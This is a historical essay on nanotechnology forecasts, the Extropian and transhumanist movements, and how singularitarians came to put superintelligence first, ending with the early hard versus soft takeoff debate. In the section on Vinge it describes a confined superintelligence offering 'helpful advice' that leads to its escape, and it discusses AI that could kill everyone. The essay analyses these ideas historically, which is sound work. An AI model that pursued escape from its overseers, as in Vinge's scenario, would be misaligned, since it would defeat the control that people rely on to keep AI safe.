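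Foresight tried to answer the complaint that it had no plan. It published a *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems* in 2007 with the research organisation Battelle and the Waitt Family Foundation, and Jones agreed to join the working group. Randall (2007), in *Working Group Proceedings Nanotechnology Roadmap*, described one of the more practical ideas. A builder covers a surface with atoms that keep it from reacting, then removes them only where the next piece should go. Laboratories could already do something like this. In the 1990s a group at the University of Illinois had coated silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and removed chosen atoms with a current from a probe, and an Australian team later used the method to put single phosphorus atoms in chosen places.

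The lack of funding is a good defence of the conditional forecasts, such as Drexler's to Gore, because nobody ever ran the programme they assumed. It does little to defend the unconditional ones, since a forecaster who says 2015 is also predicting that people will pay for the work and that scientists will want to do it. Money alone would probably not have made the dates right either. Governments funded probe microscopes, protein engineering and DNA chemistry generously, and researchers still spent decades on steps that Drexler had put at the start of his plan.

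### What laboratories can do in 2026

Protein design, which Drexler proposed as the first stage in 1981, has progressed the most. Researchers now use AI to design proteins not found in nature, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on designing such proteins. Nobody has completed the second stage, in which protein machines would build tougher machines that can work outside water.

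DNA nanotechnology has also become an active field. In DNA origami, short strands fold a long one into a planned shape. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) describes structures that move and uses in sensors, drug delivery and electronics. It lists stability, cost-effective manufacture and large-scale production among the remaining obstacles.

The work closest to Drexler's original proposal uses probe microscopes. Normally a sharp tip moves over a sample, but two papers from 2026 describe an inverted version, in which specially made molecules on a surface serve as the tools and the probe carries the workpiece. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), published in May, reports building carbon structures on hydrogen-coated silicon. In June, a team at CBN Nano Technologies,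 an Ottawa company, reported adding carbon atoms to bare silicon and removing silicon atoms from it in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026). Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, contrasts this approach with ordinary synthesis, in which chemists mix ingredients and let them meet by chance.

These results count against the point Smalley argued hardest. The method brings molecules together in the right position and orientation, and bonds form without heat, light or the injected electrons that Hla's team had needed. Mechanical motion can therefore direct precise chemistry, at least for a few reactions on silicon. Smalley's fallback claim, that the list of such reactions would be very short, could still be correct, and the list is short now.

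Speed is a larger problem. According to Platt, the robot arm that Drexler and Merkle were designing in 1993 had about four million atoms. A microscope that placed one atom every minute, without stopping or making a mistake, would need more than seven years to build it. At that rate, a complete assembler of a billion atoms would take about 1,900 years. Automation may help. *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (AZoNano, 2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that can move individual molecules into place. Drexler's solution was to have assemblers build more assemblers, but that only helps once the first one exists. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), a sympathetic survey, still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal.

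## Why did the Extropians combine libertarianism, life extension and technology forecasts?

The Extropians looked forward to assemblers and also wanted unlimited lifespans, settlements in space and far less government. Max More held most of these views before the movement began. McClellan reports that while studying at Oxford in the mid-1980s, More became the first person in Europe to sign a cryonics contract with Alcor. He met Tom Bell, another graduate student, after moving to Los Angeles for his doctorate.

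According to the Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bell coined the word "extropy" in January 1988. *The Subculture*, an online history, reports that he and More printed fifty copies of the first issue of their magazine that autumn. They set up the Extropy Institute a few years later, and in 1995 it was still an office upstairs in More's apartment.

*The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) points out that the magazine's first issue already named libertarian politics among its subjects. Readers who disliked libertarianism therefore had a reason to stop reading, even if they very much wanted to live for centuries. Some of the clustering probably began with who chose to read the magazine, before any of them had debated each other.

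### The Extropian Principles

More set out the shared outlook in a short document that he kept revising. By the early 1990s it had five principles, whose initials spelled BEST DO IT SO.

Boundless Expansion meant seeking more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and a future beyond the Earth. A 1992 text on the Lifeboat Foundation's site also lists "personal power" as an aim, but More had changed this to "effectiveness" by 1996. Self-Transformation meant improving one's own mind and body, if necessary by experiment. Under this heading in *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) opposed any government that imposed its own judgement of what was safe to try. Dynamic Optimism called for confidence that leads to action, rather than faith that God, the state or extraterrestrials will solve our problems. Intelligent Technology meant using science to overcome biological limits, and eventually merging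 with machines. Spontaneous Order covered politics and economics, with the free market as its main example.

| January 1996 | October 1998 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress | Improvement matters more than growth |
| Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation | More adds relationships with other people |
| Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism | More drops a sentence about the singularity |
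| Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology | Technology is a means and not an end |
| Spontaneous Order | Open Society | Free markets are no longer essential |
| None | Self-Direction | New |
| None | Rational Thinking | New |

The later version of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) contains forecasts, although they have no dates. More saw no shortage of resources for growth, expected life to spread beyond the Earth, and named artificial intelligence and molecular nanotechnology among the causes of enormous change in the coming decades. His statement that the document "deliberately does not specify particular beliefs, technologies, or conclusions" is therefore not quite right.

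The 1996 version included a reading list, and Max More recommended its first ten books to anyone who wanted to understand the Extropian worldview. They included *Engines of Creation*, Hans Moravec's book on the future of robots, Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues that markets could replace the state altogether. A newcomer who followed his advice would therefore learn about the economics and the technology together.

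### From spontaneous order to open society

A spontaneous order is a pattern that arises from many separate actions without anyone planning it. Market prices are the standard example in economics, and More added ecosystems, brains and biological evolution. *Order Without Orderers* (More, 1991), which introduced the idea to the magazine's readers, presented it as a constraint on what transhumanists should do. They wanted powerful technologies that would change society enormously, so he thought they had a duty to consider limits on how they pursued their goals. The Extropians thus combined libertarianism with their other beliefs partly as a safety rule.

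More argued on economic grounds that no group of experts can know enough to run a society. Because prices reflect knowledge scattered among millions of people, he expected free markets to produce the progress that longer lives and better minds require. In 1996 he even listed democracy, along with feudalism and authoritarianism, among the systems people were leaving behind.

This argument also depends on the premise that markets handle new technology better than governments do. They may in many cases, but governments had paid for much of the science on which Drexler's plans relied. Believing that assemblers are possible is not a reason to accept the premise.

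The term "spontaneous order" sounded scientific, which made the gap easier to miss. In September 1996 a newcomer named Jeff Dee told the mailing list that the term had made him think of evolution and complexity theory, but that Extropians seemed to mean a kind of society. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, replied that many members were most interested in the social meaning, or at least that it produced the most messages. Evolution proves that order can arise without a planner, but not that people will like the result. The Extropians clearly disliked one result of evolution, that human bodies age.

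More had noticed part of this problem. In August 1996 he told the list that for well over a year he had been thinking of removing the principle, because few people understood it and it might imply that Extropians liked all spontaneous orders. He planned to replace it with "Self-Ownership". In September 1998 he posted a new draft, *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998), and asked for criticism. Dan Fabulich objected that ownership is a political idea, and More agreed that it mostly was.

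A month later More gave up markets as a fundamental principle too. He still thought they were usually the best way to organise things, but he wanted the document to be compatible with another member J. Maxwell Legg's proposal for a system without money, if anyone could make it work. Ten days later he announced the near-final text in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, with "Open Society" in place of "Spontaneous Order". Under the new principle Extropians supported free speech, experiment and the rule of law. They could accept even bureaucratic institutions, as long as people were free to leave them.

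In *v2.5 vs v3.0*, an exchange from October 2000, one member complained that the new version dropped principles she had been "chanting over the years". Another suspected political correctness, which More found "quite annoying". He explained that "Boundless Expansion" had made people think of paving over the universe. More, who had assembled this bundle of beliefs, aptly described the principles as "more like attractors than axioms", meaning that they came from a network of connected ideas and not from one ultimate value.

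By 2003, More was telling readers of *Principles of Extropy* that they were free to "reject, modify, or affirm each principle separately" (More, 2003). In its FAQ, however, the Extropy Institute set political limits. It allowed members to disagree about how much government they wanted, and even to favour public money for basic research, but it ruled out socialist Extropians along with Stalinist, fascist and theocratic ones.

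### The mailing list, the names and the cryonics contracts

According to Hughes, most Extropians took part only by email and never met another Extropian in person. The index of the *Extropians* email list for August 2000 has 1,633 messages, or about 53 a day. Their subjects include telomerase, nanotubes, gun control, copyright, the safety of tofu and the sinking of the Russian submarine *Kursk*. At the end of that month Eugene Leitl, a regular contributor, begged the others to send fewer one-liners and "me-too's".

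The institute also held conferences, the first in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994. Moravec gave the keynote, on how robots would inevitably supersede people, and Drexler also spoke. The journalist Ed Regis attended, and his article in *Wired* made the group much better known. The 1999 conference focused on life extension and genetic engineering.

Some members took new names. Max More was born Max O'Connor, and Bostrom quotes him as saying that the new name would be "a constant reminder to keep moving forward". McClellan also met or heard of Jay Prime Positive, Mark Plus and Simon! D. Levy. Romana Machado, who worked at Apple, had taken her name from a character in *Doctor Who* before she became interested in the Extropians, so a new name was not necessarily a sign of loyalty to the group.

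McClellan writes that many members came to the Extropians through cryonics. One was Regina Pancake, who built props for science fiction films and signed up to be frozen after a car crash. In the FAQ, Dave Krieger argued that freezing damages tissue mainly by cracking it, and that the edges of the cracks still fit together, so machines with molecular precision would have a good chance of repairing them. He also gave Ralph Merkle's argument that people who sign up will live if cryonics works, while people who don't will be dead whether it works or not.

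Merkle's comparison leaves out the price. Signing up makes sense only if

chance of revival × value of revival > cost of the contract

and nobody could estimate the chance well. Krieger himself called it "small but finite". The FAQ also gave cryonics as an example of something about which Extropians might disagree.

### Logic, temperament or the group?

Assemblers are logically linked to cryonics because they could repair cells, and a few less obvious connections are logical too. For example, More told McClellan that Extropians should care about the environment because they expected to be around to live in it.

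Libertarianism is harder to derive. Someone who wants to test treatments on his own body has good reason to resist drug regulators. But More also wanted the oceans and the air to be privately owned, which has nothing to do with self-experimentation. And someone who wants a cure for ageing might just as reasonably ask the government to spend more on research.

Temperament fits the life stories better. More and Pancake had signed up for cryonics before they became Extropians, and More was a libertarian before he led the movement. In a 1994 remark that Hughes quotes, Sandberg said that people generally link transhumanism "to their previous political views". He thought the libertarian version was the most common online because its supporters were the best organised. Hughes adds that the European transhumanists of the late 1990s were much less attracted to a stateless market than the Americans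 were. If the politics followed from the technology, the Europeans should have reached the same politics.

The best evidence for group influence comes from Bell, one of the founders, who wrote an article called "Extropia" for the magazine's winter 1991–92 issue and posted its abstract to the list in 1998. He urged Extropians to start building a community of their own to protect their hopes "from apathy and doubt". That aim seems at odds with the high value the group placed on criticism.

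Hughes describes a harsh atmosphere on the list, with frequent attacks on divergent views, and says that some women left because of its adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argument. He was a socialist and an officer of a rival organisation, so he was not a neutral witness, but a poll of the list in early 2002 supports his picture of who remained. More than 80 per cent of respondents were male, more than half were under 30, and 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists. The poll cannot show whether dissenters left, never joined or changed their minds, because all three would produce the same figures.

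Max More asked for objections when he revised the principles, accepted several, and removed a principle that most members probably liked. This is evidence that the group did not simply enforce agreement.

### Values or facts?

On 31 August 2000 the economist Robin Hanson answered Leitl's plea for better messages with *Do we differ more on values or facts?* (Hanson 2000), which asked why people on the list disagreed with outsiders about many decisions. They disagreed about facts if they had different opinions about the likely path of technology or the effect of government intervention on economic growth, and about values if they cared more about the distant future or less about inequality. The line was hard to draw even for Hanson, who counted expecting more dramatic technological progress as a value.

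If Extropians disagreed with intelligent outsiders about facts, they ought to worry that the outsiders knew something they didn't. If the disagreement was about values, there was little left to discuss, and advocacy would mostly mean finding people who hadn't considered the matter and "getting them to pick sides".

Finney thought that many apparent disagreements about values were disagreements about facts. For example, someone who hates the idea of uploading may be assuming that an uploaded mind would have no emotions. He also believed that most people tend to adopt the values of those around them, so persuading and organising some people would eventually bring in others. Finney, himself a member of the group, saw this tendency as a reason for hope, and it is also the group explanation for why beliefs cluster.

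Hanson then proposed a test. Members had all explained their ideas to spouses, friends and colleagues, so they should be able to estimate what fraction of these people came to agree. If the fraction was small, ignorance of the ideas could not explain most of the opposition. The fraction would also help show whether members agreed because of logic or a shared temperament, since a sound argument should persuade many kinds of people, not just those with similar temperaments.

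Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that most "ordinary mortals" understood the singularity on the first try, and the difficult ones were people who thought they knew something. Hanson said his own experience was very different and people who think they know things often do, but neither gave a count.

Hanson summed up the replies five days later and found only one straight answer, John Clark's "Values I think." Bell had argued that nearly all values depend on factual assumptions, and that at the deepest level almost everyone wants the same things. If so, the Extropians' belief in markets was a factual claim, and evidence about how markets and governments perform should have been able to change it.

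### Betting on one claim at a time

Hanson had already proposed a method for settling factual disputes. In an "idea futures" market, people would trade tickets that pay one dollar if a disputed claim turns out to be true. Suppose that tickets on the claim "somebody will build an assembler by 2015" sell for 30 cents. The price implies a chance of about 30 per cent, and a buyer who puts the chance at p expects to gain

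p − 0.30 dollars per ticket

A believer who gives the claim a 60 per cent chance therefore expects to make 30 cents on each ticket, and a sceptic who gives it 10 per cent can profit by selling. McClellan described the plan as borrowing tricks from the stock market to speed up human thought.

Such a market would also separate bundled beliefs, because traders bet on each claim individually. A trader who trusted Drexler's chemistry but thought frozen brains were beyond repair could bet on assemblers and against cryonics. Members who accepted every claim out of loyalty would lose money to those who judged each one on its merits.

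Betting markets work best for claims with a clear test and a near date. Few people want to lock up money for a century to bet on whether doctors will revive a cryonics patient, and no judge could easily rule on whether free markets are best for technology. Accordingly, Hanson later proposed that voters choose a society's goals and betting markets estimate which policies were likely to achieve them. His slogan was "vote on values, bet on beliefs", and a discussion with nearly that title appears in the list's index for August 2000.

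### A broader transhumanism

Nick Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. Bostrom writes that they wanted an organisation for transhumanists across the political spectrum, free from the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier groups. Max More helped with its founding documents. The association shared the Extropians' hopes of defeating ageing, raising intelligence and leaving the planet, but it endorsed no party or political programme. Its FAQ suggested that a society worried about unequal access to enhancement could tax the rich and provide free services. Its declaration warned that a disaster or war involving advanced technology might wipe out intelligent life.

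Hughes recalls a tense reception from the Extropians, although their institute later became an affiliate of the World Transhumanist Association (WTA). In January 2006, critics were still calling the WTA socialist. Hughes, by then its executive director and a member of the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980, replied on the Extropians' mailing list with the results of two member surveys. The table adds up the answers Hughes reported in *Politics of the WTA* (2006).

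| Politics | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarians, including European liberals | 23% | 22% |
| Socialists, including left anarchists | 14% | 17% |
| Progressives, greens, social democrats and US-style liberals | 21% | 21% |
| Moderates | 7% | 8% |
| Conservatives | 4% | 2% |
| Supporters of some future political system | 8% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 7% |
| Not political | 15% | 12% |

Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, reports more than 1,100 responses across the two surveys, about 45 per cent of them from the United States, though he dates the first survey to 2004. If roughly 550 people answered each survey, changes of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

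The difference from the Extropians' list is much larger. Libertarians and anarchists made up 56 per cent of the list's respondents in 2002, but at most about a third of the association's members, counting every left anarchist and libertarian socialist. The two polls used different categories, and each organisation attracted people who liked its politics. Still, many people evidently accepted the technological hopes without the libertarianism. In 2000 Hughes exposed a neo-Nazi site that had joined a network of transhumanist websites. The association responded in 2002 by declaring doctrines of racial supremacy incompatible with transhumanism.

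Later surveys suggest that politics remained the part of this combination that transhumanists shared least. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Hughes directed, published early results from a 2012 survey with 818 responses. It reported that most transhumanists were white, male, educated, urban and not religious, but that no political view had a large majority.

Beliefs about technology clustered more tightly. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) describes a 2013 survey in which almost half of the respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism, a quarter supported only transhumanism, and a third supported neither, so almost nobody supported singularitarianism alone. If about 70 per cent supported transhumanism and 45 per cent supported singularitarianism, independent opinions would lead only about 32 per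 cent (0.70 × 0.45) to support both.

The Extropians shared a general outlook but did not agree on every forecast. In the 2002 poll of their list, respondents on average expected the next breakthrough or upheaval that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" to come in 2017, but 21 per cent expected no such event. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds 2008) discusses the association's third survey, in which almost a third of respondents predicted an abrupt, cataclysmic social change by 2040. Reynolds, a critic of the movement, took this to mean that they were promoting technologies they expected to do great harm, but some may have meant only a very sudden change.

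Bolder predictions drew less agreement. IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* gives early results from a 2009 poll in which about one in ten respondents agreed that the first person to live a thousand years had already been born. Even fewer agreed that uploading was bound to happen or that doctors would revive some of the people already in cryonic storage. But agreeing with these statements required near certainty, so a person who gave revival a one in four chance could have answered no and still paid for a cryonics contract.

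## How did singularitarians come to put superintelligence first?

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, began a 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on "the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He meant a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. His reasoning, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, was that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

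The argument doesn't establish how large the explosion would be. If each new machine added only half as much improvement as the one before, the total gain (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) would never exceed twice the first. Good also added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. In 1998 he wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to turn the argument into a movement, changed his mind in a similar way in about three years.

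### What Vinge added

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's argument at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers might become intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might link themselves very closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on improvements in hardware, which had been steady for decades, so he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

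Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed. If so, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Engineers might then find chips too complicated to keep improving, and progress would level off in a golden age.

Good had allowed that a superhuman machine might be docile, but Vinge thought it would be no more a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Drexler had proposed confining such machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. One day for the jailers would give the prisoner about 2,700 years to think of "helpful advice" that led to an escape. Vinge thought building rules into the machine's mind was no better, because rules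 strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than an unrestricted rival.

Vinge also argued that competition would defeat any ban. If a country outlawed the research, somebody else would get there first, so if the singularity could happen, it would. The premise supports only a weaker conclusion, that a ban would be hard to keep. Vinge was uneasy about where his argument led, and listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer, but decided he couldn't be sure, because evolution has made people treat competition as deadly.

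### A list for people who would act

Yudkowsky first came across the word "singularity" in a collection of Vinge's stories. By December 1996, aged 17, Yudkowsky was arguing about it on the Extropians' list, where he thought another member pictured it as a single "wham" instead of one that kept repeating. Most members treated the singularity as one subject among many, but Yudkowsky wanted to make it the main one.

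In April 1999 Yudkowsky announced a separate mailing list. Its charter gives the launch date as 11 March, apparently a slip for April. According to the announcement, *LIST*, people had three complaints about the Extropians' list: too little talk about what to do now, too few members with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. Yudkowsky would therefore approve each subscriber. He wrote that Singularitarians had more brains than money, so he would relax the standards enough to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested.

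The charter also excluded ethics, philosophy and the question of "whether a future is desirable in principle". Members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal, but had to return to the Extropians for a longer discussion. This rule made sense for a working group, but it excluded the subject that later changed the founder's mind.

The Extropian Mark Plus coined the name "singularitarian", according to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*. An early definition covered anyone who promoted the idea that technology would cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) narrowed it to people who worked to bring one about. He also insisted that the singularity meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In a letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, he complained that people were using "singularity" for rapid change in general.

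He set out nine principles, but only four were part of the definition. A singularitarian had to want greater-than-human intelligence (Singularity), act to create it (Activism), rely on technology rather than magic or destiny (Ultratechnology), and accept the same fate as everyone else (Globalism). Someone who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave other people behind did not qualify.

The other five described what most singularitarians believed. Apotheosis was the hope of endless growth for every human being. Intelligence meant valuing intelligence above any ideology, including singularitarianism. Independence meant pursuing the goal personally, without leaders. Yudkowsky replied "This is not a cult" when a member of the Extropians' list jokingly proposed the name "Eliezerarians".

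The two remaining principles, Solidarity and Nonsuppression, contain the case for hurrying. Under Solidarity, Yudkowsky even considered a superintelligence that would certainly exterminate humanity. He thought people might still want to build it, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

### Future shock levels

In 1999 Yudkowsky also published a scale of "future shock", a phrase the writer Alvin Toffler had popularized for the distress of living through too much change. The scale ranked people by the most extreme technology they could consider calmly.

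| Level | Typical subjects | People he placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyday modern technology | Most people |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to 100 | Scientists, programmers, early adopters |
| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets | Science fiction fans |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI, uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| 4 | The singularity, vastly superhuman minds | Singularitarians and hardly anyone else |

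The scale was partly a guide to persuasion. Someone who still worried about virtual reality might be ready to hear about medical immortality but would probably find uploading frightening. The Foresight Institute, in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, tells readers that they have probably found their own level if lower ones seem boring and higher ones "look flaky". It calls the scale "a key tool of memetic engineering" (deliberately shaping ideas so that they spread) but says it does not endorse any level as correct.

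The SL4 list took its name from the top level. A long-time member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky thought most people could not think coherently about technology too many levels above what they knew, and SL4 was for people who could. In 2002 Yudkowsky was still warning newcomers that the list preferred advanced subjects to "rehashing the basics".

People soon confused being calm about an idea with believing it. By October 2000 Yudkowsky had noticed that nearly everyone used the levels to describe what fascinated them, although he had meant them to describe what people could "take in stride". *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* later discussed the assumption that higher levels were more correct. A former singularitarian replied that he could comfortably discuss any scenario, however wild, without expecting it to happen, and that the people who thought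 higher levels were more correct were those at the higher levels.

The scale also assumed that these attitudes came in a fixed order. A person could be either at ease with or alarmed by each of the four levels above everyday technology, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, but the scale allowed only five. It left out, for example, someone who was calm about superintelligence but disturbed by uploading. Worse, it made disagreement easy to mistake for fear. A chemist who rejected assemblers on chemical grounds could look like someone who wasn't ready for them.

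### The race against nanotechnology

In January 2000, Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) proposed an institution to carry out the work. At the time, he wanted volunteers to develop AI as open-source software and so start a new industry. After he and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute that July, he added a note that much of the plan was obsolete and that the institute did not intend to use an open-source method.

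Why the hurry? Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher (and not the journalist who had debated Drexler), quotes a long passage from one of Yudkowsky's 1999 essays. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, understands it as a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute. Together with the *Principles*, it gives this argument:

1. Nanotechnology is near, probably no later than 2010.
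2. Somebody will almost certainly use it to destroy humanity.
3. Trying to suppress it would make matters worse.
4. A superintelligence could prevent the disaster.
5. People should therefore build a superintelligence first, as quickly as they can.

Yudkowsky supported the early date by noting that laboratories could already make any DNA sequence, turn it into a protein, and position single atoms with a probe. He wrote that, with a time machine, 100 kilobytes of information from the future could specify a protein that would lead to nanotechnology overnight. The difficulty was that nobody knew which protein to make. He had also seen a trend line that reached the atomic scale around 2035, but he discounted it because it predated the microscope that could move atoms.

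His certainty about misuse relied partly on a long-run argument. Civilisation would keep changing until it either created superintelligence or wiped itself out, since only those two outcomes were permanent. If the chance of a fatal war is p each year, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which approaches zero as long as p stays above some fixed minimum. At 1 per cent a year, however, humanity would have an even chance of lasting 69 years. The argument gives a reason to build superintelligence eventually. A deadline ten years away requires a much higher annual risk, and for that Yudkowsky had only his expectation that nanotechnology would quickly lead to a worldwide war.

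Under Nonsuppression he explained why he would not try to delay nanotechnology. He argued, as Drexler had, that a ban in the democracies would leave it to rogue states and terrorists. He also thought that regulation of one technology would spread to others, including AI, that enthusiasts for different technologies would waste their efforts sabotaging one another, and that AI might need hardware made by nanotechnology. These are serious objections, but they are hard to reconcile with near certainty of a fatal war. If the aim is for one technology to arrive before another, slowing the second by five years helps as much as speeding up the first by five. Someone who expected the worse one to kill everybody should have been willing to sacrifice a great deal for even a partial delay.

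The remaining assumption was that the superintelligence would be safe. In October 2000 the institute's website stated that its proposed design would be friendly to humanity, and that the institute would not exist if its members thought otherwise. The effect of this assumption is easier to see in a formula:

chance of survival = P(AI first) × P(AI is safe) + P(nanotechnology first) × P(people survive it)

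Hurrying AI development raises the chance that AI comes before nanotechnology, but if it leaves less time for safety work, it also lowers the chance that the AI is safe. The numbers in the table are invented, including the 10 per cent chance of surviving nanotechnology if it comes first.

| Situation | AI comes first | AI is safe | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology near, careful AI work | 30% | 80% | 31% |
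| Nanotechnology near, hurried AI work | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| Nanotechnology distant, careful AI work | 96% | 80% | 77% |
| Nanotechnology distant, hurried AI work | 99% | 50% | 50% |

Hurrying to build AI slightly improves the chance of survival if nanotechnology is close, even though it makes the AI more dangerous, but it greatly reduces that chance if nanotechnology is far away. Singularitarians therefore based their timetable for AI on a forecast of when assemblers would arrive, and that forecast was wrong. Anyone who also believed, as Yudkowsky did in the late 1990s, that AI would be safe however quickly people built it would see no downside to hurrying.

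He also had another reason for speed. About 150,000 people die every day, and he expected superintelligence to end death. This reason didn't depend on anyone building an assembler. But early in 1999 he had told the Extropians' list that, from an altruistic point of view, he didn't care whether the singularity came now or in ten thousand years. He was in a rush because he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving to see it.

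Bostrom made a more careful version of the argument in a 2002 paper on extinction risks. He reasoned that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, and that having it early would help them deal with nanotechnology, while having nanotechnology early would do little to make superintelligence safer. His argument for this order doesn't depend on when either technology arrives.

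### From hurrying to stopping

Yudkowsky had a philosophical reason for thinking superintelligence would be safe. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls believing in 1997 that any superintelligence would know better than people what was right, and would automatically do it. He thought he could ignore the possibility that nothing was really right, because then nothing anyone did would matter. He later saw that he had equated what is right with an argument that would compel every possible mind, when a machine could understand human morality perfectly and still not be motivated to follow it.

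In 2000 he began to work on how to give an AI a morality. By his own account, he first justified "Friendly AI" as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless. Having a fallback let him admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and later 20 per cent. Good, a Bayesian statistician, had reasoned similarly about religion. According to Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability because no evidence can change a probability of zero.

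The April 2001 revision of the *Principles* dates from the middle of this change. Yudkowsky wrote in it that a superintelligence would "probably" be extremely ethical, but that it was "unknown" whether its ethics would look to people like kindness. That year he also wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length treatment of the problem for the institute. In the book's list of policies, he marked relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. He had given up the open-source project but still wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

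In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the decisive moment to late 2002. A better understanding of optimisation, the search for outcomes that score highly on some goal, led him to reconsider what his 1997 designs would have done. He concluded that, so far as they were coherent, they would have killed everyone. Although he had accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he had believed "the Singularity was invulnerable". He now decided that he had to stop and say he did not yet know how to build an AI safely, since being better than rival projects would not save anyone if the best project was still fatal.

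He wrote this six years later, in a series of essays meant to teach clear thinking, and the story suits its lesson very well. The 2001 text supports the part of the story about gradual change. The long-time SL4 member also remembers Yudkowsky arguing on the list that AI was dangerous by default. The member says this eventually convinced him but never convinced some others.

Ben Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's public account of his early mistakes was incomplete. Yudkowsky wrote at length about having neglected the danger of AI, but Garfinkel, who had not read all of his work, knew of no similar account of why Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology so soon. Garfinkel warns that he deliberately selected bad predictions to discuss and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty at the time. The omission still matters, because someone can correct a mistake about whether AI is safe without getting better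 at judging when a technology will arrive.

Much of the old bundle of beliefs survived. Yudkowsky still considered superintelligence the most important event in human history, and in 2005 he was still looking for a handful of brilliant programmers to build it. He still thought technology's defenders were mostly right about the harm done by regulation, though he had more sympathy for technology's critics. Nanotechnology also remained, but in a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson he described it as something that a superintelligent AI would develop for itself.

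The sense of a deadline also outlasted its original reason. In December 2002, around the time of his change of mind, Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see somebody try to enhance human intelligence instead, with at least $100 million a year in funding. He thought humanity was not attentive enough to fund it, and meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking". Cheaper computers would let other people build an unsafe AI, whether or not anyone built an assembler.

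## What was the early dispute over hard and soft takeoff?

People who agreed about cryonics, uploading and the coming of superhuman minds disagreed sharply about how quickly a human-level AI would become vastly more intelligent. The urgency of the singularitarians' work depended partly on the answer. If the process took decades, people could study the machine and correct their mistakes along the way, but if it took a weekend, its makers would have to get everything right beforehand.

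### The September 1998 discussion

Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too widely to examine the idea properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vernor Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, including Hanson, Max More, Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the science fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin. Those who were invited but did not comment included Drexler, Minsky, Moravec and I. J. Good. Vinge replied to the comments, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' email list.

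Few contributors denied that superhuman intelligence was possible. In *Singularity*, a post to the list, Hanson (1998) identified timing as the central issue. Most thoughtful people would grant that a billion more years of technology might produce a world beyond our imagination, but Vinge expected that much change within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

Hanson's main objections came from economics. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, he criticised the image of an engineer who makes himself 1 per cent smarter, then uses the extra intelligence to do it again sooner. This process keeps accelerating only if each improvement is as easy to find as the last, and people usually make the easiest improvements first. Factory workers, for example, improve more slowly as they gain practice. Computers had made engineers much more capable without speeding up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of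 chip performance, because chips had become harder to design. Hanson also argued that faster thinking would raise output once but would not make it grow faster for ever.

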